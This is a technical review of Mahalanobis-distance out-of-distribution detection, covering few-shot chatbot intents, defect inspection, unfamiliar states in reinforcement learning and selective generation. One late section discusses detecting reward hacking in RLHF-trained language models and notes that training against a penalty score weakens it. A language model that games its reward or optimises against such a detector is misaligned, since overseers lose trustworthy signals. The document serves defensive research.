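Jayasimha Talur and two colleagues at Amazon tested the covariance on its own in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*. The paper, which has a 2023 copyright notice, compares the distance only with methods from 2021 or earlier. It builds on *Revisiting Mahalanobis Distance for Transformer-Based Out-of-Domain Detection* by Podolskiy et al., which found that the distance detected unfamiliar requests better than other methods when training data were plentiful.

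Talur and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model with 768 features, on five examples of each intent (60 in total) from ROSTD, a set of requests to a virtual assistant. They then ran the full training set of about 30,000 requests through the network and computed the covariance from samples of different sizes. The last row of the table comes from Podolskiy et al., who trained the network on all the data.

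| Examples for training the network | Points for the covariance | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per intent | 60 | 0.850 | 75.4% |
| 5 per intent | about 30,000 | 0.989 | 4.9% |
| all | about 30,000 | 0.998 | 1.0% |

The first two rows use the same training procedure and OOD requests, so the features are equally good and only the covariance differs. Improving the covariance closes 0.139 of the 0.148 AUROC gap between the first and last rows, or about 94%. Five examples per intent were therefore enough to learn features that separate familiar from unfamiliar requests, but far too few to estimate the covariance of those features.

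The paper doesn't specify which examples supplied the class means. If the means also came from the larger samples, they account for some of the improvement, though probably not much. For Gaussian features with a known covariance, estimating a class mean from five examples raises the standard deviation of a familiar input's D² from 39 to 47. It also raises the average from 768 to 922, but this shift affects familiar and unfamiliar inputs alike.

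AUROC rose sharply up to about 400 data points and only modestly after that. Talur and colleagues attribute the poor results to a singular covariance matrix, but with 768 features the matrix is still singular at 400 points. Most of the improvement came from the data covering more directions in feature space, well before the matrix became invertible.

The covariance formula subtracts the overall mean, so the extra points don't need class labels. A designer with five labelled requests per intent and a few hundred unlabelled ones could probably get much of the same benefit, as long as the unlabelled requests are in-distribution.

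### How much regularisation recovers

A new chatbot may have no requests beyond its training examples, so Talur and colleagues compared ways of estimating the covariance from those examples alone, averaging over 20 random draws. They used ROSTD, a coarse version of ROSTD with three intents, SNIPS with five known intents, and CLINC150 with 150. The table gives AUROCs, ordered by the number of points available for estimating the covariance. The last column shows the best of three scores that use no covariance: the largest softmax probability, the energy score and a gradient-based score.

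| Dataset | Examples per intent | Points | Pseudo-inverse | Diagonal | Ledoit-Wolf | Best score without a covariance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, coarse | 5 | 15 | 0.714 | 0.948 | 0.949 | 0.934 |
| SNIPS | 5 | 25 | 0.766 | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.893 |
| ROSTD, coarse | 10 | 30 | 0.872 | 0.960 | 0.965 | 0.954 |
| SNIPS | 10 | 50 | 0.853 | 0.906 | 0.907 | 0.898 |
| ROSTD | 5 | 60 | 0.851 | 0.939 | 0.943 | 0.939 |
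| ROSTD | 10 | 120 | 0.944 | 0.968 | 0.973 | 0.970 |
| CLINC150 | 5 | 750 | 0.943 | 0.944 | 0.948 | 0.950 |
| CLINC150 | 10 | 1,500 | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.960 | 0.960 |

On ROSTD with five examples per intent, Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage raises the AUROC from 0.851 to 0.943. The covariance estimated from 30,000 points gives 0.989, so shrinkage recovers about two thirds of the loss. Recovering the rest requires information about the features that the 60 examples don't contain.

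The largest gain is on coarse ROSTD with 15 points. At a cutoff that catches 95% of OOD requests, the pseudo-inverse also rejects 66% of legitimate requests, while Ledoit-Wolf rejects 16%. A chatbot that rejected 16% of legitimate requests would still annoy its users.

Regularisation mostly improves the Mahalanobis distance only enough to match simpler scores. The regularised distance beats the best simpler score by at most 0.015, and does not beat it on CLINC150. On these datasets, a designer who already has a trained classifier would lose little by using the energy score instead.

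With 1,500 points on CLINC150, the ordinary sample covariance does as well as the shrunken one. Its distances are still about twice as large as they should be, but this barely affects their ranking. When Talur and colleagues trained on subsets of CLINC150's intents, with ten examples per intent, shrinkage had a large advantage when there were few intents and almost none when there were many.

Although more classes improve the covariance estimate, adding intents made detection harder for every estimator. As the number of intents rose from 3 to 20, the distance from an OOD request to the nearest class mean fell by 20%, because more classes leave less empty space between them.

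Talur and colleagues call the diagonal and shrinkage estimators "robust", but these estimators give every example full weight, so they don't limit the influence of outliers. If one of five examples has the wrong label, it moves the class mean a fifth of the way towards itself, and shrinking the covariance doesn't correct that.

### Why the diagonal does nearly as well

The diagonal estimator ignores every correlation, yet on the small datasets it matches Ledoit-Wolf to within 0.005. One reason is that there is too little data to estimate the 294,528 correlations among 768 features. With 15 points, the estimated correlation between two unrelated features has a standard error of about 0.27, so moderate real correlations are hard to tell from chance ones. Borrowing data from other classes, as the hierarchical Bayesian models do, can't solve this on coarse ROSTD because all three classes together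 have only 15 examples.

The other reason is that the pseudo-inverse's failure has a simpler cause than missing correlations. Fifteen points vary in at most 14 directions, so the pseudo-inverse ignores at least 754 of the 768. The diagonal estimate and shrinkage both give some weight to those directions, though they distribute it very differently.

Talur and colleagues also tested shrinkage with a fixed intensity of 0.1. If m is the average eigenvalue, the 14 nonzero eigenvalues average 55m. Shrinkage reduces them to about 49m on average and raises the zero eigenvalues to 0.1m. A deviation in a direction the training data never covered then counts roughly 500 times as much as an equal deviation in a typical direction they did cover. This estimator's AUROC was 0.949, the same as Ledoit-Wolf's, and the two differed by at most about 0.001 on any dataset.

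When such different weightings give the same result, the test mainly shows that the neglected directions must be given some weight. It provides little evidence about which covariance is most accurate. Talur and colleagues did not include the Euclidean distance, which weights all directions equally, so their results can't show whether even the 768 separate variances help.

The correlations may still contain useful information that 60 points are too few to estimate. The covariance from 30,000 points reached 0.989 on ROSTD, compared with 0.939 for the diagonal from 60 points, but some of that difference could come from better variances. A diagonal estimate from the same 30,000 points would have shown how much. On CLINC150 with 1,500 points, the diagonal does worst of all the covariance estimators. Its deficit of about 0.003 is small but larger than the variation between repeats, so correlations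 start to help a little there.

### Industrial inspection with hundreds of images

Correlations mattered much more in an earlier study of manufacturing defects. Rippel, Mertens and Merhof used MVTec AD, a collection of photographs of 15 kinds of object and texture, with only defect-free images for training. They extracted features with EfficientNet-B4, a classifier pretrained on ImageNet, without training it further. They fitted one Gaussian to the features for each kind, using Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage. The best single layer had 272 features.

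| Distance from the mean | Information used | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean | mean only | 0.829 |
| Standardised Euclidean | mean and variances | 0.851 |
| Mahalanobis with Ledoit-Wolf | mean, variances and correlations | 0.967 |

Adding the variances helped only slightly, while adding the correlations removed more than three quarters of the remaining error. Sample size partly explains this. Lendering, Akdag and Bondarev (2026) say in *SubspaceAD* that methods trained on full datasets need hundreds of defect-free images per category, or about one for each of the 272 features. Chatbot data with five examples per intent had between one point per 51 features and one per feature.

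The kind of anomaly probably matters too. A scratched part still looks mostly like a good one, so its features may each stay within their normal range while their combination becomes unusual. A request on an unfamiliar topic may shift many features at once, which a diagonal estimator can detect. No experiment here varied the sample size and the kind of anomaly separately.

When Rippel and colleagues kept only the directions that explained the first 99% of the variance, the AUROC fell from 0.967 to 0.934. The low-variance directions that explained the last 1% gave 0.961 on their own. Their final detector used only low-variance directions, summed the distances over all nine layers, and averaged 0.958. The best earlier result they cite was 0.855, and the same network reached 0.963 when they trained it on examples of the defects.

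Despite these AUROCs, the false-alarm rates were far above their targets when Rippel and colleagues set cutoffs from the chi-square distribution. With a smaller network and a target of 0.3%, the detector flagged 99.8% of normal images. Adding altered copies of the images to the training data lowered the rates, but not to their targets.

| Network | Features | AUROC | False alarms at a target of 4.6% | False alarms at a target of 0.3% |
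|---|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B0 | 192 | 0.932 | 19.3% | 13.5% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | 272 | 0.971 | 56.0% | 44.7% |

The network that ranked images better had about three times as many false alarms. Shrinkage doesn't make the chi-square cutoff valid, so a designer with few examples still has to reserve some of them to set the cutoff.

### Inspection from one to four images

More recent inspection methods work with one, two or four normal images and avoid the shortage of samples by treating each small image patch as a separate data point. Lendering and colleagues use DINOv2, a network trained on unlabelled images, to compute 1,536 features for each patch. An image at their resolution has 2,304 patches, and they add 30 rotated copies, so one photograph supplies about 71,000 feature vectors.

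These vectors are far from independent. They can show how the surface varies across one part, but they contain no information about how one good part differs from another.

Lendering and colleagues score patches without inverting the covariance. They find the directions that explain 99% of the variance and score a patch by the squared length of its component orthogonal to them. Deviations along the main directions don't affect the score and all others count equally, so the score doesn't depend on exact estimates of the smallest eigenvalues.

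With a single image per category, this method had an AUROC of 0.971 on MVTec AD, higher than the 0.958 Rippel and colleagues got with the full training sets. On VisA, another inspection dataset, it scored 0.932, compared with 0.799 for PatchCore, which stores patches and measures the distance to the nearest one.

Most of that difference comes from the simple covariance model's network features, which are much better than the 2020 detector's. When Pröll and Hegenbart gave PatchCore the same DINOv2 features in *One Subspace Is Not Enough* (2026), PatchCore's score came within 0.016 of the subspace method's on VisA.

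Lendering and colleagues also report that the AUROC fell below 0.5 when they kept all the directions, and they take this as confirmation that anomalies lie mainly in the directions they otherwise discard. But when the model keeps every direction, nothing is left outside them and every patch scores zero apart from rounding error, so the AUROC would collapse wherever the anomalies were.

Pröll and Hegenbart divide the patches into up to 128 clusters and find the main directions in each cluster separately. A patch's score is its smallest residual over all the clusters. To keep the estimates stable, they limit the number of clusters so that each has at least 20 patches on average. Image AUROC on MVTec AD reached 0.973 with one image and 0.986 with four.

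In the VisA ablations, giving the clusters separate means but the same directions reduced the AUROC to that of a single subspace, whereas giving them separate directions but a common mean kept the full improvement. A class-conditional Mahalanobis detector does the opposite, using separate means and a tied covariance. Tying the covariance is sensible when each class has five examples, but a single image can provide enough patches to estimate a separate covariance for each cluster.

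Splitting the patches into clusters raised the AUROC by 0.028 on average for VisA's circuit boards, but lowered it by 0.007 for images of a single object. A simple object's patches vary little, so splitting them gains nothing and makes each cluster's estimate noisier.

### Shrinkage when samples are plentiful

Shrinkage can also matter when there are many more samples than features. *MM++* (Hossain, Bhuian and colleagues, 2026) combines the normalised features of a network's penultimate layer with those of an earlier layer and computes a single distance from their joint covariance. An input whose features look normal in each layer separately can then have a large distance because the combination is unusual. For the vision transformer tested, this doubles the number of features from 768 to 1,536.

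The detector was fitted on ImageNet-LT, a version of ImageNet with about 115,000 training images spread unevenly over the classes. The out-of-distribution inputs in this comparison were ImageNet photographs with added corruptions such as noise and blur.

| Features | Covariance inverse | AUROC | FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer | ordinary | 0.749 | 73.1% |
| Two layers | pseudo-inverse | 0.761 | 71.3% |
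| Two layers | Ledoit-Wolf | 0.844 | 53.8% |

Without shrinkage, the second layer added almost nothing. A shortage of samples can't easily explain this, because 75 images per feature should distort the eigenvalues only mildly. For independent Gaussian data with equal true variances, the sample eigenvalues would fall between about 0.78 and 1.24 times the true variance.

A more likely cause is that the two layers carry much of the same information, so some combinations of their features hardly vary. Inverting the covariance gives these combinations extreme weights, and even light shrinkage limits those weights. This explanation fits Hossain and colleagues' results for the penultimate layer alone, where Ledoit-Wolf shrinkage changed the AUROC by less than 0.001 with either 115,000 or 1.28 million images.

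The joint distance helped with some kinds of unfamiliar input but not others. With a different transformer, EVA02-S14, it raised the AUROC for corrupted photographs from 0.752 to 0.893 compared with the normalised single-layer distance, but lowered the AUROC for NINCO's photographs of unfamiliar objects from 0.884 to 0.821.

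## Flagging unfamiliar states and reward-model inputs

Reinforcement learning adjusts an agent's policy, the rule that picks its action in each state, to collect more reward. The reward is reliable only in states like those the designer checked. A distance detector can flag other states by computing D² for the state, or for the input to a learned reward model, before the agent acts on the reward. If D² exceeds a cutoff, the agent does something cautious, such as stopping, asking a person or switching to a simpler controller.

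### A terrain that was missing from training

In the main example from Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the designer tests the grid-world robot from the first section only on maps of dirt, grass and targets. The environment where the robot is deployed also contains lava, which the reward doesn't penalise, so a robot that takes the reward literally drives through it.

In the simplest version, the robot has one on-or-off indicator per terrain, including lava. Suppose a Mahalanobis detector is fitted to training cells that are 69% dirt, 30% grass and 1% target. The lava indicator is 0 in all of these cells, so its variance is 0.

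| Cell | D², pseudo-inverse | D², ridge of 0.1 | D², ridge of 0.001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| dirt | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| grass | 2.3 | 1.9 | 2.3 |
| target | 99 | 12.9 | 93 |
| lava | 10.6 | 14.8 | 1,343 |

The pseudo-inverse gives the lava indicator no weight because it never varied. Lava's score of 10.6 comes entirely from the other three indicators being zero. Any cutoff that lets the robot reach its target also lets it into the lava. In a map with only dirt and grass, in the 70:30 ratio used in the experiments, lava would score 0.19, lower than either familiar terrain.

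With a ridge ε, the lava indicator adds 1/ε to the distance. The three familiar indicators add another 1/(3ε), because they always summed to 1 in training but sum to 0 in a lava cell.

Choosing the size of the ridge means guessing how common the missing terrain is. An indicator that is on in a share q of cells has variance q(1 - q), so a ridge of 0.001 corresponds to lava covering about 0.1% of the world, and a ridge of 0.1 corresponds to about 11%. With the larger ridge, lava scores barely higher than the target, so the ridge should be well below the share of the rarest terrain the robot has to enter.

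The amount of data limits how small a ridge the designer can justify. If none of n independent cells contains lava, then lava's true share of cells is below about 3/n with 95% confidence, so a ridge of 0.001 needs about 3,000 cells. Neighbouring cells in these maps tend to match, so the designer needs even more. The 1% chi-square cutoff for four features, 13.3, is also too strict, because it would keep the robot away from its own target.

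A harder version has no indicators. Each cell produces 50 raw features from a Gaussian whose mean and covariance depend on the terrain, as a class-conditional detector with separate covariances assumes. The designer either fits a linear reward to 1,000 examples of the known terrains, or trains a classifier to label each cell as dirt, grass or target and assigns the reward by label. The second design fails more often, because the classifier is fairly likely to label at least one lava cell as a target. The detector needs the raw features because the labels alone would not show anything unusual.

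### What the robot does after an alarm

The fallback needs its own reward. If flagged cells got the same reward as grass, -0.2, the robot would cross one cell of lava to avoid two of grass. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead sample many reward functions that would have produced similar behaviour in training, and plan for the worst of them.

Taking the worst reward separately at each step worked better than taking one worst reward for the whole path, probably because a single sampled reward then only has to penalize lava, rather than every doubtful terrain at once.

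The planner also needs a reference point, because rewards are relative. Fixing the starting cell's value at zero makes the robot stay where it is when it is very uncertain. Using the average features of its training behaviour worked best, and this makes the robot look for a route like those it took in training.

With this kind of caution, the robot avoids lava, but it would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. A distance detector has the same drawback. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that telling lava from gold will require asking the designer questions.

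### Game states, with actions as classes

In *A Simple Unified Framework for Anomaly Detection in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Sun and colleagues (2021) adapted the class-conditional detector to agents that play Atari games. The policy network ends in a softmax over actions, so they treated each action as a class with its own mean and covariance. They reduced the 512 penultimate-layer features to 50 principal components and used the 5% chi-square cutoff. A robust version replaced each mean and covariance with MCD estimates.

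Each test set was half normal states and half altered ones, so a detector that never raised an alarm would be 50% accurate. The table shows some of the accuracies for detectors fitted on clean data. Adversarial states contain small pixel changes chosen to make the policy take its worst action.

| Game | Altered states | Standardised Euclidean | Mahalanobis | Robust Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
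| Breakout | random noise | 60.1% | 63.3% | 88.5% |
| Breakout | adversarial | 94.8% | 95.3% | 92.6% |
| Breakout | Space Invaders screens | 49.7% | 50.3% | 89.0% |
| Enduro | Fishing Derby screens | 50.1% | 78.4% | 95.9% |
| Tutankham | Enduro screens | 97.1% | 99.1% | 94.9% |
| Asterix | Space Invaders screens | 49.1% | 49.4% | 46.4% |

The robust version's lead is surprising, because the fitting data contained no outliers. Part of the lead may come from the cutoff. On Enduro, the robust version's accuracy levelled off at 95.9%, which implies a false-alarm rate of about 8% if it caught every altered state. The ordinary version reached 99.4%, which implies a rate of about 1% on the same assumption. Both had a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, so the robust version's boundary was much tighter. But doubling the nominal rate to 10% left the ordinary version at chance on Breakout with Space Invaders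 screens, so the cutoff can't easily explain the whole lead.

The ordinary version's rate is low partly because Zhang and colleagues compare the smallest of several class distances with the chi-square distribution. Only the distance from a state's own class follows that distribution, and the smallest distance is never larger than that one.

Individual figures are also unstable. For Fishing Derby with Tutankham screens, the paper reports the robust version's accuracy as both 62.0% and 88.5% under the same stated settings. On Asterix, the robust version flagged Space Invaders screens less often than normal ones, which would happen if the Space Invaders screens activated the network weakly and produced features near the class means.

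Contaminating the fitting data gave mixed results. When 10% of the fitting states for Tutankham were Fishing Derby screens, the robust version still reached 95.6% accuracy, while the ordinary one fell from 66.7% to 50.5%. But on Asterix, contamination with 1% Breakout screens cut the robust version's accuracy from 94.7% to 45.1%, even though an MCD fit should easily withstand that much. The policy may have responded to most of the Breakout screens with the same rarely used action, so that they dominated that action's class. Or the contamination may already have shifted the principal components, which Zhang and colleagues computed without a robust method.

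Actions are a poor substitute for image classes in other ways too. "Move left" can be correct in many unrelated scenes, so its features may form several clusters, and a detector that fits a single Gaussian to them will accept states that fall in the gaps. The policy also samples actions from its softmax probabilities, so the same state may be labeled "left" once and "right" the next time. An agent that sets a steering angle has no discrete actions to use as classes.

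### Correlated states and a changing policy

Zhang and colleagues also ran the detector during training, removing suspicious trajectories before they could affect the policy. They estimated each action's covariance from the latest 10,240 states, or 20 per feature when they used all 512 features. At the correlation of 0.95 from the earlier example, these states would provide about as much information as 525 independent ones, barely more than one per feature.

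In this setting, the Mahalanobis versions did not consistently beat the standardised Euclidean distance, and Zhang and colleagues suggest noisy covariance estimates as a cause. They also found that accurate detection sometimes raised the game score only slightly.

Correlation also affects the threshold, because false alarms tend to come in bursts. A designer can set the conformal threshold on whole episodes instead of single states. If the threshold is the largest D² seen in 99 held-out episodes, a new exchangeable episode has at most a 1% chance of raising any false alarm.

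Exchangeability fails when the policy changes. As a game-playing policy improves, it reaches levels that the earlier policy never reached, and a detector fitted to the earlier states flags the new ones as anomalies. Zhang and colleagues solve this with a moving window, refitting the detector as the policy learns. But if the policy drifts slowly into bad states, the refitted detector stops flagging them. In their experiments, the first half of training was free of outliers, so the detector was first fitted to clean data, which a real system may not have.

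### Faults that show only between states

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors, including a Mahalanobis distance with a ridge, on an agent that lands a simulated spacecraft. Several detected corrupted observations and sudden regime changes well, but delayed observations and changes in how the craft responded to actions remained difficult to detect.

A delayed observation is a genuine, familiar state that arrives late, so a distance computed on single states has little to detect. The framework also allows the distance to use a whole transition, which joins a state s, an action a and the next state s′ into one vector. The same decomposition as for the thermometers then gives

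D²(s, a, s′) = D²(s, a) + eᵀV⁻¹e

where e is the error of the best linear prediction of s′ from s and a, and V is the covariance of that error in normal operation. Suppose firing the engine normally raises the craft's speed by 1, with a standard deviation of 0.1. If the engine fails and the speed stays the same, the error is ten standard deviations and adds about 100 to D², even if every value is familiar.

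However, the prediction is linear, while an engine's effect depends on which way the craft is pointing. A constant delay is even harder to detect because the recorded states still follow one another as usual. Only the actions are misaligned with the states, and this is detectable only if an action's effect can be distinguished from ordinary variation.

In their benchmark, Mittag and colleagues rerun the simulator for faults in actions or dynamics, because the policy reacts to the fault and changes the states that follow. They also compare scores after a fault with normal scores from the same time step, because otherwise a detector could get credit for giving high scores late in every landing.

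### Outliers in a reward model

Developers often train language models using a reward model, a network that learns to predict which responses people prefer from their choices between pairs. This training can push the language model towards responses that score well for the wrong reasons, which is called reward hacking.

Miao, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*, use Mahalanobis distance to detect reward hacking. Their reward model, InfoRM, compresses each response into a short list of features and is trained to discard information that doesn't help predict preferences. They fit a mean and covariance to the features of responses the language model gave before reinforcement learning. A later response counts as an outlier if its D² exceeds the 1% chi-square cutoff, and they use the share of outliers to measure how severe the hacking is.

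Across four language models and fifteen datasets, responses that GPT-4 labelled as hacked had much larger Mahalanobis distances than other responses. During training against a standard reward model, the share of outliers stayed low at first and then rose sharply. In a comparison on one model and dataset, the covariance helped separate hacked from normal responses, whose Euclidean distances overlapped heavily.

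This evidence is limited because GPT-4's labels were based on known patterns, such as excessive caution, irrelevant answers and repetition. Both the labels and the detector might miss a plausible but false answer. The outlier share is also an uncertain estimate of prevalence, because Miao and colleagues trim the data to an inner ellipsoid to make them closer to Gaussian. With two features, keeping the inner 95% without rescaling the covariance would raise the false-alarm rate from 1% to 2.1%.

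The result also depends on the features. In a standard reward model, outliers did not reliably correspond to hacked responses, so a designer can't assume that a large distance means a bad reward in every reward model.

Miao and colleagues also subtract a multiple of the distance D from the reward during training. In tests on Llama 2 with GPT-4 as the judge, responses from models trained with this penalty won 39.2% of comparisons against those from models trained without it and lost 16.3% on prompts about harmlessness, with the rest tied. On prompts about helpfulness, where reward hacking was rarer, they won 28.2% and lost 24.2%. Training optimises against any score used as a penalty, so a low score afterwards is weaker evidence that the output is normal.

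### When a language model should abstain

Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, applied the Mahalanobis distance to models that summarise or translate text. They averaged the network's final-layer features over all the words in the input, did the same for the output, and fitted one Gaussian to each set of averages. For the summariser, which was trained on BBC articles, they fitted the Gaussians to 10,000 of those articles. For the translator, they used 100,000 sentence pairs and 512 features, or about 195 examples per feature.

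The usual relative distance would be 0 for every input because these tasks have no classes, so Ren and colleagues fitted the background to a broad collection of web text. They compared both distances with perplexity, which is high when the model assigned low probabilities to the words in its output. The table gives AUROCs.

| Task | OOD text | Perplexity | Plain, input | Relative, input | Plain, output | Relative, output |
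|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Summaries | chat dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Translation | Koran | 0.657 | 0.737 | 0.957 | 0.838 | 0.939 |
| Translation | computing | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Translation | law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.482 | 0.355 |

Perplexity was worse than chance at flagging CNN and Daily Mail articles, because the model was typically more confident about them than about BBC articles. A common failure was summarising a CNN article as "All images are copyrighted". The output distance was much better at detecting these articles than the input distance, probably because bad summaries look unlike real ones even when the articles look alike.

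A simple classifier trained to separate the in-distribution features from the web text often did even better, with an AUROC of 0.997 for CNN and Daily Mail inputs. The distance relies on a single Gaussian, which can fit text features badly. *Rainproof* (2022) shows a translation model whose input features form several clusters with an empty middle, as in the two-cluster example.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong rewards

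Legal text shared much of its vocabulary with the training data, and the translator handled it well, so abstaining on it because it came from a different collection would have been a mistake. The AUROCs on legal text therefore make all the detectors look worse than they were.

Ren and colleagues measured how well each score predicted quality, using people's ratings as the measure of quality for the summaries. They used Kendall's rank correlation, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on as many pairs as they disagree on. The distances used as scores are relative Mahalanobis distances.

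| Score for summaries | BBC articles only | All articles and dialogues |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.300 |
| Input distance | 0.015 | 0.336 |
| Output distance | 0.053 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity and output distance combined | 0.250 | 0.415 |

Among familiar articles, the distance had almost no relation to summary quality. It became useful only when the set included unfamiliar text, where perplexity is weakest. On chat dialogues alone, perplexity's correlation with quality was 0.068. A score combining distance and perplexity gave the best average quality at almost every abstention rate, for both summaries and translations.

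Linear regression shows exactly when novelty and reward error go together. Suppose a designer fits a linear reward to n labelled examples with label noise of standard deviation σ. If the true reward is linear, the standard error of the predicted reward at a new point is

σ √(1/n + D²/(n-1))

so the uncertainty grows with the Mahalanobis distance. With 1,000 examples and 50 features, as in the harder lava experiment, it is about 0.23σ at a typical D² of 50 and 2.2σ at a D² of 5,000. Along a direction that never varied in training, D² is infinite and the data place no limit on the reward. Software that solves the regression with a pseudo-inverse gives the lava indicator a reward weight of zero, so the reward and a pseudo-inverse detector ignore the lava together.

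A large distance therefore means that the prediction is uncertain, but it may still be right. For example, the usual reward for reaching a target may still apply when the target is in an unfamiliar place.

The formula also leaves out errors that more data would not remove. Miao and colleagues describe how raters often favour detailed answers, so a reward model learns to favour length itself. A long, empty answer may resemble thousands of training responses and have an ordinary D², yet its reward is too high. Distance from the training data cannot reveal this kind of error because the training data contains it. Detecting it requires checking the rewards of familiar inputs directly, for example by having people rate a random sample of them.
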